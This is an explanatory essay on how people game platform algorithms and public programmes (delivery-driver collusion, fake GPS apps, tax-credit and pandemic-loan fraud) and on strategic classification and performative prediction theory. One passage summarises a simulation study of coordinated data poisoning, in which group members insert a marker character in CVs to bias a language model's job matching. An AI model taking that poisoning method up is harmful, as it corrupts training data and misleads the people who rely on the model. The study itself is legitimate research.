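Drivers for DoorDash, the largest food-delivery platform in the United States, refused low-paying orders to raise their pay. In Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos noticed that when one driver declined an order, DoorDash offered it to another for slightly more. In October 2019 they started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow and urged members to refuse any delivery that paid less than $7. By April 2021 the group had 40,000 members, according to Bloomberg's *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021).

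#DeclineNow was algorithmic collective action, since members refused orders not only to avoid losing money but also to raise the price for whoever came next. At the time DoorDash paid at least $3 an order, and drivers estimated that each refusal added about 25 cents. An order that started at $3 therefore needed 16 refusals to reach $7, and a single acceptance along the way would end the process. If 90% of the drivers who receive the offer refuse, the chance of 16 refusals in a row is only about 19%. If half of them refuse, it is one in 65,536.

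*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) models who gains when a group of drivers refuses low offers. One order arrives each minute, and each delivery takes half an hour. The platform offers the order to a randomly chosen free driver, starting at $4 and adding 25 cents after each refusal. Members of the group hold out for $7, so an order must be refused 12 times before one of them will take it. Everyone else accepts any offer.

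Average pay across all drivers always rises in this model, but the members may not benefit. If nine of ten available drivers are members, the tenth has about a 75% chance of getting the next order, at an average of $5.14 instead of $4. The nine members share the remaining 25% chance of a $7 order. Economists call the tenth driver a free-rider, someone who benefits from a joint effort without contributing to it.

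The result depends on the number of drivers relative to the available work. When drivers are scarce, nobody can undercut the members, and each member earns $6 an hour more than a non-member by making two deliveries an hour at $7 instead of $4. As the surplus of drivers grows, free-riders do better than members unless a very large share of drivers joins. Sigg and colleagues cite a study of a large Asian city in which 200 to 650 ride-hailing drivers competed for fewer than 75 jobs.

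The model is probably too favourable to members when drivers are scarce, because in it the platform may offer an order again to the driver who just refused it. A lone free driver can therefore keep refusing until the pay reaches $7, whereas Levy and Kanelopoulos had seen DoorDash offer the order to somebody else. On the other hand, the model may understate members' influence because its payment rule is fixed, and even small groups can considerably influence algorithms that learn from their data.

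Sigg and colleagues suggest that members work in shifts. Suppose 80 of 120 drivers are members. If they all work at once, two-thirds of the drivers online follow the rule, but there are four times as many drivers as the work requires. If the members divide into four shifts, only 60 drivers are online at a time, twice as many as needed. Members then make up only a third of the drivers online, so an order is less likely to reach $7. In the simulations, shifts help when the group is large enough to offset this.

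There is little evidence that #DeclineNow raised DoorDash's pay. Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers' #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* describes a small test by a drivers' Facebook page. Drivers who chose their orders earned $21.15 an hour before expenses, compared with $12.41 for those who accepted everything. Both groups worked a little over nine hours. Even if the comparison was fair, it shows only that drivers earn more per hour by skipping bad orders. That will happen even if DoorDash never raises its offers, as long as enough good orders are available.

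The group's moderators suspended people who questioned the $7 minimum, and one told Bloomberg of suspending hundreds. Some drivers objected that costs and pay differ between regions, and others described bullying in the group. Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies gig work, thought the shaming might have contributed to any success the group had, because agreements like this are hard to maintain without a penalty.

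DoorDash said that drivers were free to refuse orders but that refusing them together slowed deliveries. It rewarded drivers who accepted at least 70% of offers with "Top Dasher" status. It also showed only a guaranteed minimum for each order, which left out part of the tip, so drivers could not be sure which orders were worth refusing. Some learned to load an old version of the app that revealed the full amount. Dubal pointed out that DoorDash also offered bonuses to recruit new drivers, who did not know about the $7 rule. In the model from Sigg and colleagues, adding drivers who accept everything weakens the group in two ways, by increasing the surplus and reducing the members' share.

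### False locations

Drivers in Jakarta mainly gamed dispatch. Gojek, Indonesia's largest ride-hailing company, launched its app in the months after Uber entered the country in August 2014. Gojek's algorithm favours drivers close to the pick-up point, so a dozen or more might crowd the car park of a busy McDonald's, each trying to get nearer to the middle. Even more drivers waited under shelter nearby and used apps that falsely placed them in the car park, as Vice's *Delivery Drivers Are Using Grey Market Apps* describes.

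Drivers call these apps *tuyul*, after a spirit in Indonesian folklore that steals money for its owner. Some location apps had more than 500,000 downloads. Developers sold them through chat groups for a single payment or a monthly fee that included updates and support. Buyers received instructions for hiding the software from Gojek. Drivers also swapped tricks at "base camps", the roadside stalls where they eat and charge their phones, according to the Pulitzer Center's *The Gig Workers Fighting Back Against the Algorithms* (2022).

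The harm from a false location varies widely. A driver who is one minute away from a restaurant can still collect the food almost as quickly, though the order should have gone to someone at the door. Drivers defended this by pointing out that malls and car parks often would not let them wait. A false location can also make a driver who is off sick appear to be working, so that the algorithm does not penalise the absence. At the other extreme, some drivers invented whole trips by placing an order themselves, sending the app a false route and collecting the payment without moving. The South China Morning Post's *Who pays when Indonesian ride-sharing fraud goes full throttle?* reported that drivers inflated their trip numbers to claim bonuses, and *A Survey on Graph Neural Networks for Fraud Detection* (2025) attributes part of the cheating to the targets that companies set. Police in Jakarta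 arrested groups that had made millions of rupiah from invented trips (a million rupiah was about $70).

A trick could also give Gojek more accurate information about what a driver wanted. One driver, Kejo, received mostly food orders but wanted passengers. He refused food orders for a week and had almost no work until the algorithm began to send him passengers. Drivers call this "account therapy", and some will take over another driver's phone for a week and do it for a fee. A simple setting in the app could have provided the same information at once.

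Gojek threatened to permanently suspend anyone using *tuyul* and improved its detection, but developers found new ways to evade it. The company also copied some of the unofficial features, including automatic order acceptance. A drivers' group proposed that Gojek also let drivers choose an official waiting point within a kilometre of their real location. A kilometre takes only a minute or two by motorbike, and Gojek could still reject the distant locations that fake trips require.

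Amazon Flex, a service through which drivers deliver in their own cars, offered some orders first to the driver closest to the shop, and it could locate a phone to within about 20 feet. In 2020, somebody in Chicago hung phones in trees beside Amazon delivery stations and branches of Whole Foods, a supermarket chain that Amazon owns, and linked them to the phones of drivers waiting nearby. Those drivers received offers before people sitting in their cars a block away. Roberts (2020) reported in *The bizarre reason Amazon drivers are hanging phones in trees* that an intermediary probably ran the scheme and took about $8 of the $18 that a driver earned per hour. Using several phones spread the work across many accounts, which made the scheme harder for Amazon to notice.

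Other drivers complained, and in August Amazon promised to investigate. Bloomberg published the story at the start of September, and within days drivers several miles from the shops began to receive more offers. Bloomberg's *Amazon Drivers Say Smartphones-In-Trees Scheme Has Been Thwarted* quoted a person familiar with the system as saying that Amazon needed to change only a few lines of code. One way was to stop offering orders to phones immediately outside the shop, though Amazon did not confirm that it had done this. If it did, the change also affected drivers who had not cheated, such as one in Tennessee who lived next to a Whole Foods and stopped receiving the offers that used to come every morning. Sending orders to drivers further away also makes deliveries slower, and speed had been Amazon's highest priority when it designed the system.

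### Pay that drivers cannot work out

Uber later made drivers' pay much harder to predict. In Britain it used to set the fare by time and distance, with surge on top, and keep a fixed share, most recently 25%. In February 2023 it began introducing a system in London that calculates the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using factors it only partly discloses. Drivers no longer see what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

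Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, studied the effects using records of more than 1.5 million trips, which 258 British drivers had obtained from Uber under data protection law. Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, but its median share rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber took more than half. Its share was largest on expensive trips. Adjusted for inflation, drivers' average hourly pay, counting time spent waiting, fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after.

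The researchers also tested whether a driver's experience was still useful. They trained a model on more than 60 facts about each of one year's trips and used it to predict pay in the next year. They scored it with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

| Trained on | Tested on | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.84 |
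| 2022 | 2023 | −54.02 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 0.89 |

What drivers had learned before 2023 suddenly became misleading. But with a year of recent data, the new system was about as predictable as the old one, so drivers could in principle learn it again. One driver would struggle to do this alone, because the model was trained on the pooled records of many drivers, with far more detail about each trip than anyone could remember.

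Binns and colleagues do not claim that Uber made the change to stop gaming, but opacity can still make some exploits less attractive. Drivers gain from logging off only if higher passenger prices also raise their pay, which the new system does not guarantee. Secrecy also affects how drivers respond to bad offers. One driver told the researchers about refusing two trips, hearing nothing for a while and wondering whether the algorithm was ignoring people who refuse. A driver who worries about this may accept the next trip even if it pays badly, whether or not Uber penalises refusals.

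The study cannot show how much of the fall in pay the new system caused, because the number of drivers and the demand for trips also changed. Its participants volunteered their data through an organisation that campaigns for drivers' rights, so they may have had more problems with Uber than most drivers.

### Deactivation and its mistakes

The most severe response is deactivation, which closes a driver's account. A driver who depends on one platform then loses their job. Lyft threatened deactivation after the reports from Reagan National, and Gojek used it against drivers who faked their locations. Like Google's demotion of sites that bought links, deactivation is severe enough that even a small chance of it can deter an exploit that earns only a few dollars a trip, but it also threatens honest drivers.

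A platform is likely to make mistakes when it relies on signs of cheating that also have innocent explanations. A login from an unfamiliar phone could mean that someone is renting out an account or, as in the Chicago scheme, running it from a second device, but it could also mean that the driver has bought a new phone. *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026) describes the case of Gregory Hardin, a driver with high ratings and about two years at Uber, who said the company closed his account in 2026 after he logged in on a new iPhone. The article also reports that ride-hailing platforms had removed more than 30,000 drivers in Chicago and reinstated fewer than 4% of them.

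The low rate of reinstatement could mean that the platforms were nearly always right to remove drivers, or that drivers had little chance of correcting an error. The total also covers removals for every reason, including safety complaints, not only gaming. Uber and Lyft both have a review process, which drivers and their advocates say favours the companies. In August 2026 the governor of Illinois signed a law that allows drivers to unionise and prepares the way for a new appeals process.

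## How fast exploits spread

In August 2017 and May 2019, researchers and journalists reported that Uber drivers were logging off to force a surge. Those dates don't show when a driver first tried the exploit, or how many drivers were using it in between.

Researchers need three intervals to measure the speed of an exploit. The time from a rule's launch to the first exploit shows how hard the rule was to work out. The time from the first exploit to wide use shows how quickly knowledge of it spread, and the time from wide use to a patch shows how long the platform took to respond. Researchers must also define wide use, for instance as use by 1% of the people who could profit from the exploit.

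Most cases lack at least one of these dates. People who find an exploit often keep quiet about it at first. Companies could trace the exploit's growth in their logs, but they seldom publish them, and they may announce a patch without saying when they noticed the problem. Bought links have a clear patch date of April 2012, when Google released its Penguin update. Search King was selling links by 2002, but others may have started earlier, and nobody counted the buyers over the next ten years. Exploits that fail to catch on leave hardly any trace, so the known cases probably make spreading look easier than it is.

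### Doubling every three days

Suppose 10 people use an exploit and their number doubles every three days. After t days,

users = 10 × 2^(t/3)

If an exploit starts with 10 users and the number doubles every three days, it will have about 250 users on day 14 and about 10,000 on day 30. Patching it on day 30 instead of day 14 therefore lets it reach 40 times as many users. Slowing the spread can help as much as patching sooner. If the number doubled every six days, the exploit would have 320 users on day 30, the same as on day 15 at the faster rate.

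Growth like this has to slow down eventually, because more and more of the people whom users tell will already know. If the exploit can pay off for only K people,

users = K / (1 + (K/10 − 1) × 2^(−t/3))

| Day | Users with no limit | Users if K is 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 14 | 254 | 251 |
| 30 | 10,240 | 6,775 |
| 45 | 327,680 | 18,850 |

On day 14 the two columns are almost the same, so a platform that counts the exploit's users that day cannot tell how far it will spread. The time an exploit takes to reach wide use also depends heavily on how wide use is defined. With the limit of 20,000, the exploit reaches 1% of potential users on day 13 and half of them on day 33.

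Growth can also slow because each new user of an exploit reduces the gain for the others. Only one seller's kettle can come first in a marketplace's search results, so a seller who shares a trick may be helping a rival. But a borrower who rents a stranger's credit history loses little if other borrowers do the same. The model also assumes that people learn from one another, whereas in some cases everyone learns at once from a single announcement.

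### The formula for Colombia's poverty score

In 1994 Colombian municipalities began interviewing households for the Census of the Poor, which gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the software that calculated the score, but each municipality chose when to hold interviews and processed the answers itself.

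*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) studied the records of about 18 million urban residents. Until 1997, the number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections. Many residents thought an interview was enough to qualify them, so local politicians could win favour just by holding more. Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the scoring formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more families scored just below the eligibility cut-off than just above it, and the gap kept growing until 2003.

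Much of the manipulation seems to have come from officials. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with the same score of 31, the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same survey supervisor. Nationwide, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below the cut-off and 91% were interviewed after 1997. Falsifying records is fraud by officials rather than gaming by applicants, but it still requires knowing which answers produce a low score.

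Household surveys from 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to lie about eligibility, showed no jump at 47. This suggests that the jump did not come from more families becoming poor when the economy shrank by 4.2% in 1999. The formula did not favour scores just below the cut-off either. The mix of neighbourhoods stayed fairly constant, so a shift by municipalities towards poorer ones is also an unlikely cause. The jump was larger in places where the previous mayoral election had been close, and this link appeared only in the six months before the next election. Together, these results make deliberate manipulation by far the most likely explanation.

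Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. In 2003, five years after the jump appeared, the government introduced a new questionnaire and kept the new formula secret. Camacho and Conover cite later research that found people manipulating the second census as well.

The case shows how quickly people can use a formula once they have it. It is weaker evidence of how an exploit passes from person to person, because the government gave officials the formula. The gap may have grown after 1998 because municipalities copied one another, or because they held their next round of interviews in different years.

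### A tax credit and the neighbours

Knowledge of how to game the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income American workers, spread more slowly. A parent with one child receives 34 cents for every dollar earned until the credit reaches its maximum, which was $3,050 in 2010 dollars, at earnings of about $9,000. The credit stays level as earnings rise further, then shrinks. Employers report wages to the tax authority, but self-employed people mostly report their own income. A self-employed parent with one child who earned $3,000 could report $9,000 and receive about $2,000 more, minus the payroll tax on the invented income.

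Chetty, Friedman and Saez (2012), in *Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods*, looked for people who did this in tax records covering about 78 million people from 1996 to 2009. For each area, they calculated the share of claimants with children who both had some self-employment income and reported total earnings within $500 of the lowest amount that brings the maximum credit. The share was 7.4% in Chicago and 0.6% in Rapid City, South Dakota. In 1996 the practice was common in only a few places, including southern Texas, New York City and Miami. By 2009 it had spread across much of the country, and the national share had almost tripled. If growth was steady, the share doubled about every eight years.

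The best evidence that people learned from those around them comes from people who moved house. Chetty and colleagues followed 21.9 million people who moved to a different area between 2000 and 2005. Those who went from an average area to one in the top tenth closed 53% of the gap in reporting within a year. People who moved the other way kept the larger refunds they had learned to get. If local tax enforcement or attitudes to cheating explained the pattern, people should have changed their reporting whichever way they moved.

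The number of claimants per square mile accounted for about 60% of the variation between areas in how common the practice was, while a measure of tax evasion from random audits accounted for less than 1%. The practice was more common where more people used professional tax preparers, even among residents who filed their own returns. Preparers may have taught clients who then told their neighbours, but preparers may also have opened offices where refunds were already high.

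More self-employed people than expected reported the income that maximised their refund. Audits removed about two-thirds of this excess, so most of it was misreporting. Some people used their knowledge of the tax credit honestly. After the birth of a first child, wage earners in areas where more people understood the credit were more likely to earn an amount that brought a large refund. Most of this effect came from people increasing their earnings, which the credit is meant to encourage.

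### Pandemic loans and distant friends

In April 2020 the United States launched the Paycheck Protection Program, which offered small businesses loans they would not have to repay if they met certain conditions. Private lenders handled the applications, and the government paid out $793 billion in under 15 months. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, 2024) examined about 11.5 million of these loans and flagged a loan as suspicious if, for example, the company was not properly registered, several loans went to one home address, or the borrower had reported far more employees to another relief programme.

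In the typical county, loans flagged as suspicious made up 6.9% of online lenders' loans in April 2020 and 28.7% in May 2021. In Chicago's county, the share rose from 7.7% to 27.9% between April and July 2020, doubling about every seven weeks. That is about 60 times as fast as the tax-credit exploit spread. But a rising share does not necessarily mean that more people were cheating. If 80 dishonest applicants borrow every month while the number of honest ones falls from 920 to 200, the suspicious share rises from 8% to 29%. Many honest businesses applied as soon as they could, so the seven-week figure probably overstates how fast cheating spread.

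Comparing places gives more reliable evidence. Griffin and colleagues matched postal areas with the same rate of suspicious loans in the first round but different Facebook friendships with other areas. Suspicious lending then grew much faster in the areas with strong ties to high-fraud areas. Physical distance hardly mattered once they accounted for friendships, and the results were similar when they used only friendships with people more than 500 miles away.

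Connected areas might have had similar fraud rates even if nobody shared advice, because friends tend to resemble one another. But the link hardly changed when the researchers accounted for income, education, race and other characteristics. They also matched more than 17,600 members of public social media groups to loan records by name. Members of groups whose posts used words such as "sauce" and "method", slang for instructions, had much higher rates of suspicious loans than members of more ordinary groups. Clusters of loans with the same lender, amount, industry and number of employees were also more common in connected counties, as one would expect if people were copying a template.

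Careless lenders are another possible explanation. McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes* reports that online lenders' loans were three times as likely as bank loans to show signs of fraud, though some of the lenders criticized its data and methods. Both explanations could be true, since friends may have told one another which lender asked the fewest questions. Borrowers often used the online lender that was most popular where they had friends, but friendships did not predict who used the two largest traditional banks.

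### The Chase cheque videos

In late August 2024, videos on TikTok told customers of Chase, an American bank, about a supposed glitch that gave out free money. Customers deposited cheques for money they did not have and withdrew cash before the cheques bounced. The bank treated a deposit as a proxy for money that would arrive. Within days Chase said it had fixed the problem, and in October it began suing customers over money they had not returned.

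The trick was an old form of cheque fraud, so the videos show how fast an exploit can spread, not how long it took to discover. People could withdraw the cash immediately, but the debt appeared only when the cheque failed to clear, so they could film an apparent success before anyone had a failure to report. Chase did not publish daily counts, and view counts are a poor substitute because most viewers never tried the trick.

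### How fan clubs learn

Fans of pop singers have made this kind of learning regular work. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes two years spent with 43 organisers from 12 Chinese fan clubs, who coordinate likes, comments and repeated plays to make their favourite stars more visible. The organisers start with other clubs' published tutorials, combine the parts that seem useful and try them with their own members. They check whether their comments rank above those of rival clubs, then revise the instructions and publish a new version, which the rivals can read too.

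Such tests can easily mislead. An employee of the company that runs Weibo, a large Chinese social network, told a fan club organiser that fans should concentrate on the top post in a topic. Her club tried it, the topic trended for about two hours, and she announced that the new tutorial worked. But with so many fans posting, the topic might have trended anyway. Suppose 100 clubs each try a useless tip on one topic, and 30 of those topics would have trended without it. The tip will seem to work for 30 clubs, and if only those clubs publish their results, everyone else will read 30 favourable reports.

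Some theories persist even after fans have seen them fail. According to one rumour, a video needed 100,000 plays in 24 hours to reach the trending list on Bilibili, a Chinese video site. Fans had seen videos trend with fewer plays and miss the list with more. One organiser admitted that they did not understand the mechanism and could only keep working "blindly" and experimenting. Extra plays seem to help and take little effort, so fans have no strong reason to stop.

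Advice that works for some users can backfire for others. On Weibo, long chains of replies can lift a comment if the users have paid memberships and have often interacted with the account. According to fan organisers, Weibo may treat the same replies from other users as automated and push their comments to the bottom. Smaller clubs for Korean pop stars let only qualified members use the tactic, while the much larger fan bases of Chinese celebrities tell everyone to avoid it.

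Organisers also try to make exploits easy to copy. They prefer picture instructions to videos, and they ask for repeated plays in the morning, when many fans are at a work computer that can loop a video automatically. They estimate that about 10% of a club's followers join simple daily tasks and only 3% to 5% join complicated ones. In a club with 500,000 followers, that is 50,000 people for a simple task and at most 25,000 for a complicated one. These figures are the organisers' guesses, and Xiao and colleagues did not measure how much the campaigns changed any ranking. But Weibo did respond by moving entertainment to a separate trending list in December 2020, and in 2023 the Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays in its rankings.

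Other exploits spread through people who are paid to use them. In a second pandemic programme, in which the government lent directly, Griffin and colleagues found that some agents had far more suspicious loans than chance would explain, while others had none. An agent's past rate of suspicious loans predicted their later rate well. These agents' clients do not need to understand the exploit, just as Gojek drivers who bought *tuyul* apps did not need to know how to fake a location.

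### Exploits that work alone and exploits that need a group

The dated cases use different definitions of wide use, so the table allows only a rough comparison.

| Case | Launch to first exploit | First exploit to wide use | Wide use to patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Works alone** | | | |
| Colombian poverty score | Unknown | Visible nationally within 18 months of the formula's release | About 5 years |
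| US tax credit | Unknown; in use by 1996 | Share almost tripled in 13 years | No patch by 2009 |
| Pandemic loans in Chicago's county | Probably under a month | About 3 months | Programme closed about 11 months later |
| Chase cheques | Unknown | Days | Days |
| **Needs a group** | | | |
| #DeclineNow | Unknown | 40,000 members in 18 months | No clear patch |
| Muted plays on Melon | Unknown | Unknown | Patched in 2023 |

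Among the exploits that a person can carry out alone, those that spread fastest quickly gave people a result they could show to others. A Chase customer had cash within minutes, and a pandemic borrower might have a loan within weeks. People file taxes once a year, so someone who hears about the credit in May has to wait until the next filing season to try it. How quickly an exploit produces a result probably explains more of the difference in spread than social media does, though there are too few cases to separate the two effects.

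Some exploits benefit even the first person to use them, whether or not anyone else joins, and a chatbot user who copies a working prompt also gains without others' help. Refusing low offers usually raises drivers' pay only when many of them do it, so the few early #DeclineNow members could not win over newcomers by showing them higher offers. Fan clubs have the same problem. Their organisers tell fans that the star has nobody else to depend on, and they consider members' past work when they hand out benefits such as priority access to concert tickets.

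Growth can even weaken this kind of exploit if newcomers follow the instructions badly. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) simulated a group that wanted a language model to match its members' CVs with a particular job. Members were supposed to insert a certain character every 20 words in the CVs used to train the model. When some used the wrong character or put it in the wrong place, the success rate could fall from nearly 100% to under 60%. In some tests, a group that supplied 0.25% of the CVs with 10% of its members making mistakes did better than one that supplied 0.5% with 40% making mistakes. The larger group had a third more members who followed the instructions correctly, so the mistakes must have weakened the effect of the correctly edited CVs.

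## Theory since 2016: what platforms can and cannot prevent

Most people who game an algorithm take its rule as given and look for an easy way to satisfy it. Researchers in strategic classification ask which rule a platform should choose if it knows that people will do this. The standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which appeared at a conference in 2016. Its opening example is a school that learns that pupils tend to do well if their parents own many books. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy an attic full of books and never read them.

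In the model, the platform first publishes a rule f that assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every set of features. A person with features x then makes their best response, switching to the features y that maximize f(y) − c(x, y), where c(x, y) is the cost of the change. The platform wants its decisions after people switch to match those it would have made about their original features with perfect knowledge.

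### Moving the cut-off

Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose original score is at least 600, and no one else. Approval is worth 40 to an applicant, each point added to a score costs 1, and applicants raise their scores if they at least break even. With a cut-off of 600, everyone who starts at 560 or above will get approved. The lender can approve the group it wanted by moving the cut-off to 640, because only people who start at 600 or above will pay to reach it.

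| Original score | Cut-off of 600 | Cut-off of 640 |
|---|---|---|
| 550 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 570 | Pays 30, approved | Rejected |
| 610 | Approved | Pays 30, approved |
| 650 | Approved | Approved |

With the higher cut-off, unqualified applicants give up gaming the score, but qualified ones have to start, since the applicant at 610 has to gain 30 points that don't reflect any greater likelihood of repaying.

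Hardt and colleagues proved that a platform can get arbitrarily close to the best possible rule, with manageable amounts of data and computing, when costs are "separable". This means that the cost of a change is one amount, set by the new position, minus another, set by the old position. For example, a family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 books. However complicated the published rule is, it ends up accepting everyone whose old-position amount is large enough to bring the least costly accepted position within reach, so the platform only has to choose a cut-off for that amount.

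With other cost functions, finding even a nearly optimal rule can be computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the less demanding goal of finding a rule that no small change would improve can also be intractable. Both results concern the worst case and rest on standard assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly. A lender choosing one cut-off for one score does not face this difficulty.

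Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated what spammers would lose by changing their messages, such as by removing the malware link a message was meant to spread. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and the estimates were somewhat wrong. But they simulated the spammers' responses, so the test does not show how real spammers would respond.

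### Who pays for accuracy

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure what a rule costs the people who deserve to pass it. They define the social burden as

burden of f = average, over qualified people, of the lowest cost at which f would accept them

They prove that any rule more accurate than the one that ignores gaming must increase the burden. The proof assumes that looking more qualified takes effort or money and looking less qualified takes neither. Every rule then works like a cut-off, and the platform can correct for gaming only by raising that cut-off.

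Take 1,000 applicants whose original scores are spread evenly from 500 to 700, so that 500 of them qualify.

| Cut-off | Unqualified people approved | Burden per qualified person |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 0 |
| 620 | 100 | 2 |
| 640 | 0 | 8 |

Preventing the first 100 mistakes costs each qualified applicant 2 on average, and preventing the next 100 costs another 6, so the lender might reasonably stop at 620. Milli and colleagues recommend this kind of compromise in some settings, such as disaster aid, where the people who qualify are the least able to pay to look eligible. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) shows how to train a classifier with an adjustable penalty for such social harms.

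The burden may also fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. They assumed that raising a score by one point takes everyone the same effort. Under that assumption, a higher cut-off widens the gap in how much effort qualified Black and white applicants need to reach it.

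Groups can also differ in how much effort it takes them to raise a score. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) shows that a single rule then makes mistakes that favour the group that needs less effort. Suppose each point takes half the applicants twice as much effort, so they will raise their scores by at most 20 points to get approved, while the others will go up to 40. A cut-off of 640 rejects qualified members of the first group who start between 600 and 620. A cut-off of 620 classifies that group correctly but approves unqualified members of the other group who start between 580 and 600. Any cut-off in between makes some mistakes of each kind, and a lender can rarely set a different cut-off for each group.

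Paying part of the disadvantaged group's costs can leave applicants worse off. Suppose the lender has set the cut-off at 620 because it particularly dislikes turning away good borrowers. It then offers to pay half of the disadvantaged group's costs, which brings everyone's cost to 1 a point, and raises the cut-off to 640. Its decisions are now perfect, but a subsidised applicant who starts at 610 pays 30 for thirty points instead of 20 for ten, and one who starts at 630 pays 10 instead of nothing. Nobody in either group gains, and most people who start between 580 and 640 lose. Hu and colleagues prove that such cases exist, but not that they are common.

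### When retraining settles down

A lender can choose the right cut-off in advance only if it knows how hard it is to game. Most platforms don't know this, so they wait for behaviour to change and then retrain their model on the new data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies where this retraining leads. A prediction is performative if using it changes the data it is meant to predict. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that this approach assumes people's data shift smoothly when the rule changes, without modelling what people want.

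In the example of the 1,000 applicants, everyone pays 1 for each point they add to their score. The lender starts with a cut-off of 600 and approves a score only if at least half of the people who report it turn out to be qualified. Almost everyone who reports exactly 600 is unqualified, so the lender raises the cut-off to 601. People who start at 561 or above then report 601, and the lender raises the cut-off again. The lender stops at 620 because half of the people who report exactly 620 are qualified.

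This is a stable point, meaning that retraining on the data a rule produces gives back the same rule. The best cutoff for the lender is 640, where it would make no mistakes, but the data it collects at 620 gives it no reason to change. Qualified applicants benefit from the lender's failure to find the best rule, since their burden is 2 instead of 8.

Retraining can also fail to settle. Suppose people inflate a feature more when the platform gives it more weight, which makes the feature less useful in the next round. If the current weight is θ, retraining produces a new weight of 12 − kθ, where k measures the strength of this effect. When k is 0.5, a starting weight of 4 changes to 10, 7, 8.5 and then 7.75, and approaches 8. When k is 1.5, the same starting weight changes to 6, 3, 7.5 and then 0.75, and the swings keep growing.

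The general theorem, as a later review also called *Performative Prediction* (2023) states it, is that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how much the data change when the rule changes, β measures how strongly a change in the data alters the slope of the platform's error, and γ measures how sharply the error rises on either side of the best rule. The ratio εβ/γ corresponds to k. Retraining therefore settles when people respond weakly or when one rule fits the data clearly better than its neighbours. If the error is nearly flat around its minimum, a small change in behaviour can lead the platform to choose a very different rule.

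This theorem guarantees nothing when a platform strongly influences its users, as Google influences website owners. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that retraining can settle even then, provided the outcome being predicted depends at least slightly on something the model doesn't affect, such as the real quality of an item. With a suitable adjustment to the training method, the model's weights then converge to the direction of that stable signal, however strong the model's influence is. Hardt's theorem does not cover how much people will have spent on gaming by then. Retraining may also go less smoothly in practice, since in the simulations based on Kenyan phone data, it began to do worse after about four rounds.

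### Secrecy and audits

Hardt and colleagues doubted that secrecy could solve the problem, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. Secrecy can also hurt a platform before the rules leak. In the standard model everyone knows the rule, but papers such as *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) consider people who are uncertain about it. The example of the 1,000 applicants shows why their beliefs matter.

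| Actual cut-off | What applicants believe | Unqualified approved | Qualified rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 | 200 | 0 |
| 640 | 640 | 0 | 0 |
| 600 | No idea, so they do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 640 | 600 | 0 | 200 |

If applicants have no idea what the lender wants, a secret cut-off of 600 is ideal for everyone. But suppose the lender expects gaming and secretly raises the cut-off to 640, while applicants still believe it is 600. Qualified people between 600 and 640 see no reason to raise their scores, and the lender rejects all 200 of them. Those who start between 560 and 600 raise their scores to 600 but gain nothing, because they are still rejected. Announcing the cut-off of 640 would have prevented all these mistakes.

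A platform that hides its rule therefore has to predict what people believe about the rule as well as how hard it is to game. Milli and colleagues suggest raising the cut-off gradually as people learn. They mention self-published romance writers who traded advice about Amazon's recommendation algorithm in private chat groups. A platform can hardly forecast how fast people will learn in this way.

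The platform can also keep its rule and make gaming riskier. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies that lever as the risk of an audit. Suppose the lender keeps its public cut-off at 600, audits one approved applicant in ten and imposes a fine of 400 on any who turn out to have bought points. The expected fine is 40, which equals the value of approval, so buying points no longer brings a gain and qualified applicants need not spend anything.

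If the audits wrongly accuse one honest person in twenty, the average qualified applicant loses 2 (0.1 × 0.05 × 400), compared with 8 under a cut-off of 640. But the whole loss falls on one qualified applicant in 200, who loses 400. Honest drivers face the same problem when a ride-hailing company deactivates their accounts by mistake.

### Rules that reward improvement

In the examples so far, nobody could become a better borrower. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, people can divide their effort between improvement and gaming. In the health scheme that reads a wearable device, for example, an hour of exercise adds 2 points to a member's step score and 2 to their heart-rate score. Putting the device on the dog for an hour adds 3 points to the step score only, and relaxing for an hour before a reading adds 3 to the heart-rate score only.

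If the scheme rewards only steps, the dog trick earns 3 points an hour and exercise earns 2. If it rewards the average of the two scores, exercise still earns 2 but each trick earns only 1.5. Adding a second proxy helps here because exercise improves both scores and no single trick does.

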